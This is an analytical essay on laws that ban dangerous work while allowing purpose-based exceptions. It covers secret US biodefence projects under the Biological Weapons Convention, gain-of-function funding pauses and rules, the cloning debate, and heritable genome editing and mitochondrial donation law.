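On 4 September 2001 the New York Times revealed three of the secret projects. Enemark cautions in *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent* that almost everything publicly known about them comes from the reporters who wrote that story and a book on the same subject. Enemark compares each project with the two paragraphs of Article I, the first on germs and toxins and the second on weapons and equipment.

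| Project | What it involved | Paragraph 1 | Paragraph 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear Vision (CIA, 1997–2000) | Building and testing a copy of a Soviet bomblet | Little difficulty, because the bomblet held a harmless substitute | Probably a breach |
| Bacchus (Defense Threat Reduction Agency, 1999–2000) | Assembling a small production plant from commercial equipment, to see whether terrorists could do so unnoticed | Little difficulty, because the plant made only harmless bacteria | Disputed |
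| Jefferson (Defense Intelligence Agency, 2001) | Reproducing a vaccine-resistant strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had already made | Disputed, but defensible | Not relevant |

The Bush administration justified all three as defensive. That argument is reasonable under paragraph 1, but it is much weaker for Clear Vision under paragraph 2, which has no exception for protective purposes.

Government lawyers had disagreed about Clear Vision before the tests took place. Some thought a bomblet was lawful as long as nobody intended to use it offensively. Other officials thought a weapon was by definition meant to do harm. The reporters summed up their view as "A bomb was a bomb was a bomb." Enemark agrees with these officials, arguing that a rifle is still designed to fire bullets even if someone uses it to stir a can of paint.

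Leonard, the lead American negotiator of the BWC, has also said that the treaty was never meant to allow delivery devices for defence. Otherwise any country could have built all the components of a weapon and called them protective. His later recollection matches the treaty's wording, which it could not have overridden. On this reading, even a museum run by a member state may not keep a germ bomb.

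Enemark considers the legality of Bacchus "at best questionable" because the agency had assembled everything it needed to produce a biological weapon except a dangerous microbe. That seems too strict. Paragraph 2 covers equipment designed to use germs for hostile purposes, but a production plant only makes germs, and the manufacturers had designed this plant's equipment for ordinary commercial work.

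Jefferson is the easiest of the three to justify. The Russian scientists had published their results in 1997, and the Americans wanted to know whether their own vaccine would work against the strain. Russia refused to share the strain, so the Americans planned to make no more than a gram themselves. A strict reader could still object that a germ altered to defeat a vaccine has no peaceful use in any amount. Enemark thinks it fairer to count the project as protection against a known threat, though he remains uneasy about any military effort to make anthrax harder to stop.

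The United States had long held up its annual declarations to other BWC members as a model, but they had not mentioned any of the three projects. Tucker reports that the administration seemed to imply that the declarations covered only the Defense Department. That might have excused the omission of Clear Vision, though it would also have exempted every other agency outside the department. It would not have excused the omission of Bacchus, which a Defense Department unit had run. Tucker also thinks that the United States would almost certainly have accused Iran of violating the treaty if Iran had secretly done the same work.

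### A wider exception in American law

In 1990 Congress made it a crime to develop or possess a biological agent, toxin or delivery system "for use as a weapon". The statute defines that phrase to exclude anything held for "prophylactic, protective, or other peaceful purposes".

The exception for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes" comes from paragraph 1 of Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention, where it applies only to germs and toxins. The US statute applies it to delivery systems as well. An official who orders a germ bomblet to test a detector therefore commits no crime under this law, although the United States would probably be in breach of the treaty.

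Enemark suggests that this difference may have led officials to believe that Clear Vision was legitimate. The timing is consistent with this, since the statute was seven years old when the project began, but this is an inference, and the lawyers may have had other reasons. Under international law, a state cannot use its own legislation to excuse a breach. The wider exception could protect American officials from prosecution at home, but it did not change the United States' obligations to the other members, who had no say in it.

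### Spending and plans after 2001

After the anthrax letters of autumn 2001 killed five Americans, federal money for civilian biodefence rose from $414 million in 2001 to $7.6 billion in 2005, according to Enemark, although Tucker says the $7.6 billion was the amount the administration had requested. Most biodefence work, such as training emergency crews and equipping hospitals, is plainly harmless, so the eighteenfold increase is a poor guide to how much threat assessment grew.

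A presidential directive of April 2004, however, gave threat assessment official standing. It ordered a review of new biological threats every two years and endorsed "red teaming", in which defenders act as the attacker. Much of the laboratory work was to be done at a new centre at Fort Detrick, the National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center.

Its deputy director, George Korch, described the plans that February at a military workshop on pest control. One slide listed the centre's tasks, including "modify", "stabilize" and "disperse", which are close to activities Huxsoll had told the Senate were illegal. *Biodefense crossing the line*, a commentary by Leitenberg, Richard Spertzel and the former negotiator Leonard, warned that the work might look like a breach of the BWC. The link to Korch's slides had stopped working by the time the commentary appeared.

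Gerald Parker of the Department of Homeland Security tried to reassure critics by telling Goodman (2004), in *Biodefense cost and consequence*, "We will not be intentionally enhancing pathogenicity of organisms" for speculative studies. But if reliable information showed that somebody else had made a more dangerous germ, the department might have to test its defences against it.

Other government-funded research had already gone further. In 2003 a team at Saint Louis University repeated a published Australian experiment that had made mousepox more lethal and found a combination of drugs that worked against the altered virus in mice. The team later made a similar change to cowpox, which can infect people, although nobody was known to have such a strain.

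Susan Wright, whom Enemark quotes, argued that without evidence of a threat there is no reasonable justification for making an organism of this kind. Her argument provides a usable test for the vague word "protective". Jefferson meets this test because the Russian strain existed, but the altered cowpox virus does not.

### How defence can alarm a rival

Political scientists call it a security dilemma when the steps one country takes to protect itself make other countries feel less safe. Suppose a government secretly studies how germs spread through the air to build better alarms. A rival learns of the laboratory but cannot tell what it is for, so it starts secret studies of its own. The first government discovers these and concludes that it was right to worry. Neither wanted a weapon, but both now know more about how to make one. Tucker warns that a defensive programme can gather enough momentum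 to become an offensive one.

Efforts to prevent theft can make it harder for outsiders to see that defensive research is peaceful. This happened after 2001, when the United States tightened access to laboratories that held dangerous germs.

There is good evidence that governments misread each other in this way. Soviet officials took Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons for a cover story. In 2005 the State Department accused China of keeping parts of an offensive programme, and cited papers by Chinese military scientists on how germs behave in the air. The new centre at Fort Detrick also planned to study aerosols. The Chinese papers had appeared in open journals, so publishing research is evidently not enough to remove suspicion.

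Even vaccination can look threatening. Before the 1991 Gulf War, American forces captured Iraqi soldiers who had antibodies against anthrax, and reportedly became more worried that Iraq would use it. The suspicion was reasonable in that case, because Iraq had a biological weapons programme.

There is much less evidence that governments respond by building weapons of their own. The Soviet programme was decades old when Nixon made his announcement, and neither Enemark nor Tucker names a country that started a weapons programme because of American threat assessment. Both wrote within five years of the New York Times story, so the arms race they feared was a prediction.

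The damage to American credibility is easier to show. Leitenberg asked how Washington could call Cuba's research offensive when US policy allowed small stocks of dangerous germs, research into offensive aspects and even the testing of a munition. He complained that nobody in government had answered.

### The case for studying threats

Anthony Fauci, then head of the American government's infectious disease institute, thought the critics were exaggerating. He told Goodman that the Soviet Union had made anthrax in industrial quantities and trained people to do so, whereas the United States trained people to make countermeasures, under strict regulation. Quantity and purpose both matter under paragraph 1, so this is a fair defence of most of the research, but it does not justify making a bomblet.

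Parker argued that officials cannot decide which vaccines, drugs and detectors to fund unless they know which attacks are feasible. Enemark accepts much of this, since anyone designing a defence has to understand how a germ infects people, evades the immune system, resists drugs and survives in the air.

Some defensive research requires no germs. Scientists at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated smallpox attacks on a computer, and this helped focus the debate over whether to vaccinate everybody or only selected groups. Enemark sees no legal problem with such models, though Leitenberg told Goodman that detailed simulations of how to mass-produce an agent would not be permissible.

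The case for making dangerous germs is much stronger when someone else has already made them. Tucker's main objection to making them to study imagined threats is that defenders tend to assume an enemy will solve a problem as they would. There are also so many possible modifications that preparing for one may not help against another. Enemark warns that the United States could end up in an arms race with itself.

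Both would rather have drugs that work against many germs, and an industry able to develop a new one quickly. They cite the 2003 outbreak of the lung disease SARS, when scientists soon identified the virus and produced a test for it. Enemark admits that SARS was an easier problem than an attack might be, since nobody had designed the virus to escape detection.

A dangerous strain can also do harm even if no rival reacts to it. The anthrax in the 2001 letters appears to have come from an American biodefence laboratory, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. In June 2004 news broke that a laboratory in Maryland had accidentally sent live anthrax to researchers in California who were expecting dead bacteria.

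Tucker wanted the president to renounce creating more dangerous germs for threat assessment, but would have allowed tests against strains that other countries had already made, if the president approved each test. Parker's promise was almost the same, except that Parker was willing to rely on classified evidence that a strain existed, which outsiders could not check.

In 2004 each agency judged for itself whether its research complied with the BWC. The Defense Department's review group did not answer to the State Department, which has the lead role in interpreting arms control treaties. Tucker feared that an agency's own lawyers would come under pressure to find loopholes. A new national advisory board on biosecurity could not examine research that was classified from the start.

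As a remedy, Tucker proposed a board drawn from several departments, reports to the intelligence committees in Congress, and declarations to other BWC members that named secret projects without giving technical details. In an interview in the Arms Control Association's *The 2006 Biological Weapons Convention Review Conference* (2006), Masood Khan, the Pakistani diplomat who was about to chair the conference, also said he wanted biodefence research to be open to scientific oversight.

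### The funding pause of 2014

Civilian scientists also make germs more dangerous to study them, as Kawaoka and Fouchier did with bird flu. This is one kind of gain-of-function research, a broad term for work that gives a microbe new or stronger abilities. Supporters hope it will show which natural viruses might cause a pandemic and help companies prepare vaccines.

After a series of accidents at federal laboratories, the U.S. Government (2014) announced that October that it would stop new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals, or better at spreading between them through the air. (MERS is a severe respiratory disease related to SARS.) The pause did not cover computer models, routine flu surveillance or experiments on isolated genes. Scientists who already had grants could choose whether to stop.

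A footnote allowed the head of the agency funding a project to exempt it if the work was "urgently necessary to protect the public health or national security". As with secret biodefence, the organisation making the decision had already chosen to support the research, although its head had to put the finding in writing.

Officials first identified 18 projects that the pause might affect. The number later rose to 21, and ten of those projects received exceptions, according to Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over*. Five of the ten concerned influenza and five concerned MERS (TheBlaze, 2017). KFF's *Scientists To Resume MERS Research Previously Halted By NIH* reported that some MERS researchers had permission to resume within about two months. Other exceptions came over the following years, even though the work was supposed to be urgent.

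An exemption rate of nearly half could mean that the agencies were lenient or that the pause covered projects it should not have. The number of requests the agencies refused, and their written reasons, would be better evidence than the rate.

The exception kept some research going during the pause. The government had hoped to have a new policy within a year, but it did not lift the pause until December 2017, more than three years after it began. By then, guidance on reviewing research that might create germs capable of causing a pandemic had replaced it.

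### The rules since 2017

Concern about the origins of Covid-19 led the White House to tighten its rules for risky pathogen studies again in May 2024. The new rules would require special review for more experiments, though fewer than under a 2023 proposal that had alarmed many scientists, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024).

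The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order to end federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the policy (Congressional Research Service, *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*). They missed the deadline. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts as a contractor, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay.

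The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026), defines the banned research by seven outcomes, such as making a germ spread more easily or recreating an extinct one, provided that the work could also have serious consequences for society. Earlier policies relied on lists of germs. The new definition applies to any microbe or toxin that can cause harm, and in this respect it resembles Article I.

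The policy "does not prohibit development of essential medical products" or countermeasures against biological weapons. But under a footnote to the definition, officials are to weigh the possible contribution to countermeasures against the possible harm, so a useful vaccine project could still be banned. Scientists must declare in writing whether their work might qualify as dangerous, and they or their institution can lose federal funding for up to five years if they fail to report it.

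Agency heads have also lost the power they had in 2014 to exempt a project. In a health or farming emergency, or for work critical to national security, they can ask a new federal review board for a decision within 30 days. This faster review does not exempt a project from the ban. The board checks that borderline projects fall outside it, but the funding agency makes the final decision.

The rules apply to government laboratories as well as universities. A new project like Jefferson could well fall under the ban, because weakening the effect of a vaccine is one of the seven outcomes. A new project like Clear Vision might not, because the definition covers changes to germs, not the devices that spread them. Purely computational research is exempt unless it involves a foreign country or organisation on the government's list of concerns.

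Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, thinks the new U.S. policy could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive", according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP for its article *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the government should pay for safer laboratories and better training instead of risking a ban on research used to detect and treat disease.

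The early effects partly support this complaint. Officials suspended 40 projects in 2025, about half of them related to tuberculosis, and these remain suspended under the new policy, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规引发科学界争议* (2026). Critics doubt that tuberculosis research belongs in the same category as research on pandemic viruses, because tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can treat it.

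The policy gave agencies until mid-October 2026 to create the review board and until mid-November to issue guidance. Universities have until mid-January 2027 to form review committees. The 2025 suspensions continue until the agencies issue their guidance and the new review system is in place. The ban still does not cover privately funded research at institutions that take no federal money, and the government acknowledges that it would need new legislation to stop all of it.

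## Whether permitted cloning research led towards cloned babies

Opponents of therapeutic cloning predicted that if governments let scientists clone embryos for research, somebody would go on to clone a baby. Britain licensed the research, and the United States refused to fund it but did not ban private laboratories from doing it. By late 2026 nobody had confirmed the birth of a cloned human.

The prediction therefore looks wrong. But parts of the argument behind it were right, and the part about enforcement has hardly had a test.

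### The argument against a partial ban

Leon Kass, a University of Chicago professor trained in medicine and biochemistry, had once looked for a middle way between banning all cloning and banning only cloned babies. By 2001 Kass had given up on it. In a short article for The New Republic, Kass and Callahan (2001) argued that a ban on implanting cloned embryos was bound to fail. Together with Kass's testimony to the Senate that year, the argument runs like this:

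1. Some doctors and patients want to clone a child.
2. Permitted research will fill commercial laboratories with cloned embryos, which people can trade without anybody knowing.
3. Embryos made for one purpose end up serving another. Embryos left over from fertility treatment had gone to research, so research embryos could go to fertility treatment.
4. A doctor can transfer an embryo in private, under the cover of medical confidentiality.
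5. If the state does find out, it will not force a woman to have an abortion, and the public would object to jailing her.
6. The ban will therefore deter few of those who want to break it, and cloned children will follow.

Kass and Callahan wanted the law to forbid making cloned embryos. A prosecutor would then have to prove only that somebody had put the nucleus of a body cell into an egg, not what the person meant to do next. In testimony printed in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 107-1050*, Kass warned that if Congress did nothing about cloning babies, "we shall have it soon".

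President Bush then appointed Kass to chair the new President's Council on Bioethics, whose report *Human Cloning and Human Dignity* (2002) set out both sides at length. Members who opposed therapeutic cloning also argued that research would gradually perfect the technique and make cloned children significantly more likely. Their claim is more cautious than Kass's claim that the ban would be unenforceable. The absence of a cloned child cannot refute it, since an event can become more likely and still not happen.

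All 17 members of the President's Council on Bioethics who stated a position opposed cloning babies. On cloning research, seven wanted to permit it, seven wanted a ban and three wanted a moratorium. Members who supported the research admitted that it might well improve the first step towards a cloned baby. They proposed to contain the risk by banning implantation, registering every laboratory and keeping a strict count of cloned embryos, and they thought some extra risk was worth taking for the sake of patients.

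### Slippery slopes

In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), the American law professor Volokh counts as a slippery slope any case where a decision you might like makes it materially more likely that other people will bring about one you oppose. Volokh asks whether other people will draw a line between the two decisions, not whether a logical line separates them.

Sometimes the permitted step makes the forbidden one cheaper. Volokh imagines a city voting on street cameras. Twenty per cent of voters want no cameras, 20 per cent want plain cameras, and 60 per cent want cameras with face recognition. Of those who like cameras of either kind, 30 per cent think they cost too much. A proposal for cameras with face recognition therefore fails with 42 per cent of the vote, while one for plain cameras passes with 56 per cent. Once the city has paid for the plain cameras, cost is no longer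 an objection, and adding face recognition passes with 60 per cent. Experience can lower costs too, because people make fewer mistakes with a technique they have practised.

Research that made cloning cheaper could lead a legislature to permit cloned babies only if many people already wanted them and cost was their only objection. Few people wanted them, and Kass himself told the Senate that an overwhelming majority of Americans opposed them. A cheaper technique was therefore unlikely to change the law, but a doctor with a willing patient would not need majority support to use it.

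A law can also change attitudes, because people often assume that there is a good reason for a rule and then accept other proposals that rest on the same reason. In *Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes*, Volokh adds that the effect depends on which reason people see behind the law. If the public took permission for therapeutic cloning to mean that curing disease justifies using embryos, it might then accept research on older embryos. It would have little reason to accept cloning babies, since that would not cure anyone.

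Allowing cloning research while banning cloned babies may also be too hard to enforce. As Volokh notes in *Administration Cost Slippery Slopes*, the US Supreme Court came within one vote of abolishing the obscenity exception to free speech, partly because the test for obscenity seemed hard to apply. Officials might likewise get tired of tracking cloned embryos and stop doing it.

Poor enforcement can also lead to stricter law. Volokh describes voters who mildly dislike a law but dislike seeing people flout it even more, and so vote for harsher enforcement. If a cloned pregnancy had come to light in 2003, Kass might well have got the total ban he wanted.

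### What the laboratories achieved

Britain's regulator issued its first licence for cloning research in August 2004, to a team in Newcastle. It issued another in early 2005 to Ian Wilmut, who had led the work on Dolly the sheep. The Newcastle team grew a cloned human embryo for about five days but got no stem cells from it.

South Korea's apparent large lead in cloning research was based on false claims. In 2004 Hwang Woo-suk of Seoul National University reported the first stem cells from a cloned human embryo, and in 2005 his team reported eleven more sets, nearly all matched to patients. The university's investigators found that the team had no cloned stem cells, and the journal Science retracted both papers in January 2006.

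The two papers had reported using 427 eggs. Investigators found that the team had collected more than 2,000, from over a hundred women, and Hwang admitted that junior researchers in the laboratory were among the donors. This bore out another of the opponents' warnings, that demand for eggs would put pressure on women. It also weakens the case for a strict embryo count, because a laboratory that can hide most of its eggs could probably hide an embryo.

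But the fraud was also, in effect, an accidental test of attitudes to cloned babies. For almost two years, scientists and governments believed that cloning human embryos had become practical, yet they did not become more accepting of cloned babies. During that time, South Korea's own ban on implanting cloned embryos took effect and the UN adopted its declaration against cloning.

The breakthrough came in May 2013, when Shoukhrat Mitalipov's team in Oregon obtained stem cells from cloned human embryos. In 2015, opponents renewed their warnings in The New Atlantis' *The Threat of Human Cloning*. BioEdge's *US bioethics group calls for cloning ban* quotes their fear of "the mass farming of human embryos and fetuses".

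Opponents were right that research on human embryos would improve cloning techniques. In 2015 scientists found that cloned human embryos were much more likely to survive their first week if given an enzyme that removes some of the chemical marks keeping genes switched off. In January 2018 a Chinese team announced the birth of two macaques, the first monkeys cloned from body cells, which it had produced using a closely related enzyme. But the idea of using such an enzyme had come from work on mice, so the team did not need the human research.

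| Experiment | Cloned embryos transferred | Surrogate mothers | Live births |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly the sheep, 1996 | 29 | 13 | 1 |
| Macaques from fetal cells, 2018 | 79 | 21 | 2 |
| Macaques from adult cells, 2018 | 181 | 42 | 2, both of which soon died |

These figures leave out the embryos that failed in the laboratory. Wilmut's team made 277 to get Dolly, according to The New Atlantis.

Therapeutic cloning needs an embryo to survive for only five or six days, so scientists learn less from it about the months that follow than they do from work on animals. In 2024 Chinese researchers reported a healthy cloned rhesus monkey, which they had produced by replacing the cells that form the placenta with cells from an ordinary embryo, a step that isn't needed to make stem cells. The total ban that Kass supported would have allowed these experiments because it exempted animal cloning. Both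 sides accepted that exemption, and it probably did more than any other carve-out to bring cloned babies closer.

The predicted stockpiles of cloned embryos never appeared. Human eggs are scarce, and the research uses up the embryos it makes. Supporters on the Council had pointed out in 2002 that a few cloning experiments for each disease might be enough, because laboratories could share the cells.

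A few people claimed to have gone further. Clonaid, a company linked to a religious movement that believes aliens created humanity, announced a cloned baby in December 2002 but never provided proof. In 2009 the fertility doctor Panayiotis Zavos claimed to have transferred eleven cloned embryos to four women, none of whom had a lasting pregnancy. In July 2026 the entrepreneur Bryan Johnson announced a clone of himself "as a newborn". Landymore (2026) explained in *Bryan Johnson Says He’s Cloned Himself “As a Newborn”* that Johnson had only stem cells made from his own adult cells.

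### Why there are no cloned children

Rudolf Jaenisch, a biologist who supported therapeutic cloning, told a U.S. Senate hearing what still looks like the main reason permitted research has not led to cloned babies. Most of the genes an embryo needs are switched off in a skin cell. The egg has to reset them within hours, and it usually resets some of them incorrectly. Jaenisch predicted that few cloned humans would survive to birth and that most of those would be abnormal. Prenatal tests would not help, because they detect damaged genes or chromosomes, and a clone can have a perfect DNA sequence while the wrong genes are active.

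Cloning monkeys from fetal cells took about 40 embryos and ten surrogate mothers per live birth. Anyone copying an existing adult would have to start from adult cells, and neither monkey born from adult cells survived. A secret human birth is possible, but an attempt on this scale would be hard to hide because it would involve many women and many miscarriages.

The danger of cloning also weakens Kass's argument about enforcement. Kass expected the public to oppose punishing the doctor once a cloned child was born, "unless, of course, it turns out to be severely abnormal". Jaenisch forecast that any cloned child born would most likely be abnormal, so the ban would become hard to enforce only if cloning became fairly safe.

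Demand is harder to judge. Most infertile couples can use donated eggs or sperm, and few of them would accept these odds. According to the Russian popular-science site Hi-News (2026), cloning people is dangerous, inefficient and of no use to anybody, and bans were a lesser obstacle. But pet owners pay about $50,000 to clone a dog, so some people want copies. A safe technique might attract customers who are put off by the current one.

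An alternative to therapeutic cloning also emerged in 2006, when Shinya Yamanaka's team in Kyoto added four genes to mouse skin cells and turned them into cells very like embryonic stem cells. The team did the same with human cells in 2007. The method needs no eggs and destroys no embryos. Wilmut switched to it that year, having produced no cloned stem cell lines under the British licence. The new method helps explain why there are so few cloned embryos, but it explains less about the lack of cloned babies, since stem cells are not a substitute for a cloned child.

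The New Atlantis reported in 2015 that the United States Congress had still not passed a cloning ban. Some states had their own bans, and the Food and Drug Administration claimed authority over any attempt, but the Council noted in 2002 that nobody had tested that claim. Kass had said that without a law cloned babies would come soon. They did not, which suggests that criminal penalties were not the main obstacle. Penalties may still have helped by keeping away skilled embryologists, who had careers to lose.

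### Implantation as the line

A stem-cell scientist who wanted to produce a cloned baby would need a fertility doctor and a woman willing to carry the embryo. In Britain, the regulator that licenses the research also oversees fertility clinics. Some Council members who supported the research pointed out that it gives nobody a reason to produce a cloned baby.

Under a ban on implantation, as under Kass's preferred ban, prosecutors don't have to prove intent. They only need to show that a doctor placed a cloned embryo in a womb. The Biological Weapons Convention has no equally visible step to police.

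Britain also sensibly banned implantation before it licensed any cloning research. The ban came in 2001, almost three years before the first licence. Volokh observes that people often reject a modest step they would otherwise support because they fear the next one, and that a firm legal barrier to the next step can win them over. Volokh has constitutional rights in mind, and an Act of Parliament is a weaker barrier because a later Parliament can change it. In 2015, Parliament did let clinics implant embryos made by mitochondrial donation, which uses related techniques.

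This research is also subject to a 14-day limit on growing human embryos. Opponents on the Council predicted that the limit would be relaxed if medicine stood to gain, and they were at least partly right. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research dropped its blanket prohibition on growing embryos past 14 days and recommended case-by-case review. By then scientists could keep embryos alive for almost two weeks, and the limit had begun to block experiments they wanted to do.

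The ban on implanting clones has not yet blocked anything that many scientists or patients want, so its record is weak evidence of whether it would hold if cloning became safe. Gene editing suggests that it might not hold by itself. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui used edited embryos to start pregnancies, and the world learned of it only after twin girls had been born. Kass had expected cloning to happen in much the same way, but He Jiankui, unlike would-be cloners, had a technique with a reasonable chance of producing a living child.

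## Mitochondrial donation and the legal definition of germline modification

Bans on changing the genes a child inherits face more pressure than bans on implanting clones, because such changes could keep some parents from passing on diseases. Britain legalized one such treatment, mitochondrial donation, in 2015 but kept its ban on editing embryos for a pregnancy.

### Four ways to write the ban

The Oviedo Convention, a Council of Europe treaty on medicine and human rights, has been in force since 1999. Article 13 allows doctors and scientists to modify the human genome only for "preventive, diagnostic or therapeutic purposes", and only if they do not aim to change the genome of any descendants. A doctor may therefore edit a patient's blood cells to treat a disease, but may not start a pregnancy with an edited embryo, however serious the disease. Article 13 is stricter than the BWC, which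 allows work on a pathogen for any peaceful purpose.

Because the rule refers to an aim, a cancer treatment that happened to alter a patient's sperm would not break it. Beriain, Armaza and Sánchez went much further in *Human germline editing is not prohibited by the Oviedo Convention* (2019). The Council of Europe's *Conclusions of the re-examination process of Article 13* (2022) make that position hard to defend. The Council's bioethics committees decided against amending the article, and explained that nobody may use an embryo, egg or sperm for procreation after an intervention meant to change descendants' genomes. Scientists may still research such interventions on embryos in the laboratory if the appropriate body approves.

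Britain and Germany never joined the convention but have their own bans, as the Center for Genetics and Society notes in *European Convention Continues to Ban Germline Editing*.

The American ban is a restriction on spending. Anyone who wants to test a new gene therapy on people has to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Congress attaches a paragraph, known as a rider, to the agency's annual budget that forbids it to spend money even on acknowledging an application involving an embryo with a "heritable genetic modification". Such an application is legally treated as never received, so the trial cannot begin. The rider has no exception for serious disease (text reproduced in Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues, 2020, *Supplementary Appendix Tables SA1-SA6*). Laboratories may edit embryos with private money, but another rider denies them federal funds for this work.

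A budget rider lapses unless Congress renews it. The House kept this one in its 2027 spending bill, according to Seed Today's *House approves FY27 agriculture spending bill*.

Under Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act of 1990, as amended in 2008, nobody may place an embryo in a woman unless it is a "permitted embryo", which must come from an ordinary egg and sperm, with no added cells and no alteration to its nuclear or mitochondrial DNA. Using a new technique that produces any other kind of embryo for pregnancy is therefore illegal by default. But the 2008 amendment also let ministers permit, by regulation, embryos that had gone through a process designed to prevent serious mitochondrial disease, though no clinic anywhere offered such a process at the time.

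In 2003 China's science and health ministries issued guidelines that let laboratories grow genetically modified embryos for up to 14 days but forbade anyone to implant them. The health ministry also told doctors not to treat infertility by moving the nucleus of one egg into another until the technique was safe. Breaking the embryo guidelines carried no specific penalty, so a court convicted He Jiankui of practising medicine without a licence. In December 2020 China made it a crime to implant edited or cloned embryos.

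China has made the penalty for heritable editing heavier, but its ban is now more openly provisional. Ethics guidelines of July 2024 still forbid clinical research on heritable editing, but under them the government might consider it once scientists have established its safety and effectiveness, and if society broadly agrees. *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* (Zou, Li and Tao, 2025) finds the guidelines more supportive of science in tone than earlier policies.

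### Seventy-five prohibitions, five with exceptions

Baylis and colleagues' *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (2020) found relevant policies in 96 of the 106 countries it examined. Of these 96 countries, 75 prohibited heritable editing and none expressly permitted it. Three had policies too unclear to classify, and the other 18 did not address it.

Countries agreed much less about editing embryos that stay in the laboratory. According to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Assessing the Global Policy Landscape for Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing*, 23 countries prohibited it, four of them with exceptions, and 11 permitted it. Another 56 had no policy, and six had unclear policies. Finland, one of the four countries with exceptions, lets scientists study ways of changing inherited traits if they aim to cure or prevent a serious hereditary disease, but it bars clinics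 from using genetically altered embryos.

The total of 75 is impressive, but it includes rules of varying strength, from criminal laws to a Malaysian medical council's guideline and a Vatican instruction on bioethics. Two of the survey's four authors work for the Center, which campaigns against heritable editing and has an interest in showing that the world already agrees with it. The survey does include the wording behind each classification, so readers can check it.

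Five of the 75 countries allow exceptions:

| Country | What the rule forbids | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Belgium | Implanting an embryo after research on it | Research meant to treat that embryo, or that only observes it |
| Colombia | Altering human genes | Treatment, diagnosis or research meant to relieve suffering or improve health |
| Italy | Altering the genetic inheritance of an embryo, egg or sperm | Diagnosis or treatment that protects the embryo itself, if there is no alternative |
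| Panama | Altering human genes | Removing or reducing a genetic defect or serious illness |
| United Arab Emirates | Genetic changes to eggs, sperm or fertilised eggs at fertility centres | Therapeutic changes |

All five are purpose tests, and the wording of each might allow a doctor to correct a disease in an embryo. A doctor in Colombia or Panama who relied on one would risk five or six years in prison if a court read it differently. In *Response to Levrier re* (2021), Darnovsky and colleagues explained that their survey classified the texts as written and did not try to predict what courts would do.

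Nobody appears to have used these exceptions for heritable editing. Zou and colleagues reported in 2025 that no country had officially endorsed a clinical trial.

### How mitochondrial donation works

Mitochondria supply most of a cell's energy. They have their own DNA, with 37 genes compared with about 20,000 in the nucleus, and children inherit it only from their mothers. Faults in it cause disease in roughly one in 5,000 births, and some of these diseases kill in childhood.

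Many women who carry such a fault have it in only some of their mitochondrial DNA, and the proportion varies from egg to egg. A clinic can then make several embryos by ordinary IVF, test them and choose one with little of the faulty DNA. This is unlikely to work for a woman whose eggs nearly all contain a high proportion. For these women the Newcastle Fertility Centre in England offers pronuclear transfer, which Hyslop, Blakely and colleagues (2025) describe in *Mitochondrial Donation and PGT to Reduce Risk of Mitochondrial DNA Disease*:

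1. The clinic collects eggs from the mother, and from a donor whose mitochondrial DNA it has checked for faults.
2. It injects a sperm into each egg. The sperm usually comes from the father.
3. Eight to thirteen hours later, each fertilised egg contains two pronuclei, one with the egg's nuclear DNA and one with the sperm's. An embryologist takes both pronuclei out of the donor's egg.
4. The embryologist moves the two pronuclei from the mother's egg into the emptied donor egg.
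5. The embryo grows for five or six days, and a doctor transfers it to the mother's womb or the clinic freezes it for later.

In another version, maternal spindle transfer, the embryologist moves the mother's chromosomes into a donor egg before fertilisation, so the clinic does not have to fertilise a donor egg only to remove its nuclear DNA.

A child born through mitochondrial donation has nuclear DNA from both parents and mitochondrial DNA almost entirely from the donor. Only a girl can pass the donor's mitochondria on to her children, and her daughters can pass them on in turn. Later generations can therefore inherit the genetic change, although the procedure does not edit any genes.

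### What Britain called it

In July 2014 the British Department of Health accepted that mitochondrial donation changes the germline, the genetic material that passes to later generations, but denied that this was genetic modification. It said the term had no agreed definition, so it adopted a working one that covered only heritable changes to nuclear DNA.

The House of Commons approved the regulations on 3 February 2015 by 382 votes to 128. Three weeks later the Lords voted 280 to 48 against Lord Deben's attempt to stop them (Law & Religion UK, *Mitochondrial donation approved in UK law*, 2015). When the regulations took effect that October, the fertility regulator reminded clinics that nobody in the world had yet offered the treatment (HFEA, *Introduction of new licensing and regulatory system for mitochondrial donation*, 2015).

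The regulator has to approve each woman by name. It must find a particular risk that her embryos will have mitochondrial abnormalities, and a significant risk that a child with those abnormalities would develop serious disease. Infertility alone does not qualify a woman. No one may alter the embryo's DNA after the transfer, so the ban on edited embryos also covers those with donated mitochondria.

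The government did not need its definition to make mitochondrial donation lawful, because Parliament had already created the power to permit it in 2008, and the Act's test for a permitted embryo treats nuclear and mitochondrial DNA alike. The definition was probably more useful in the debate, where ministers could tell members of Parliament that they were not voting for genetically modified babies. Critics could fairly object that the department had chosen a meaning that suited its policy. But the department had openly conceded that the technique modifies the germline, and the licensing rules would have been the same whatever the technique was called.

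The same question of classification arises in the survey. Its tables mark the British regulations as a prohibition with an exception for mitochondrial donation, but Britain is not among the five countries it counts as having exceptions.

A definition can also bring a technique under a ban. Thailand's 2015 fertility law forbids making or using an embryo with genetic material from more than two people, which appears to rule out mitochondrial donation whether or not it counts as germline modification.

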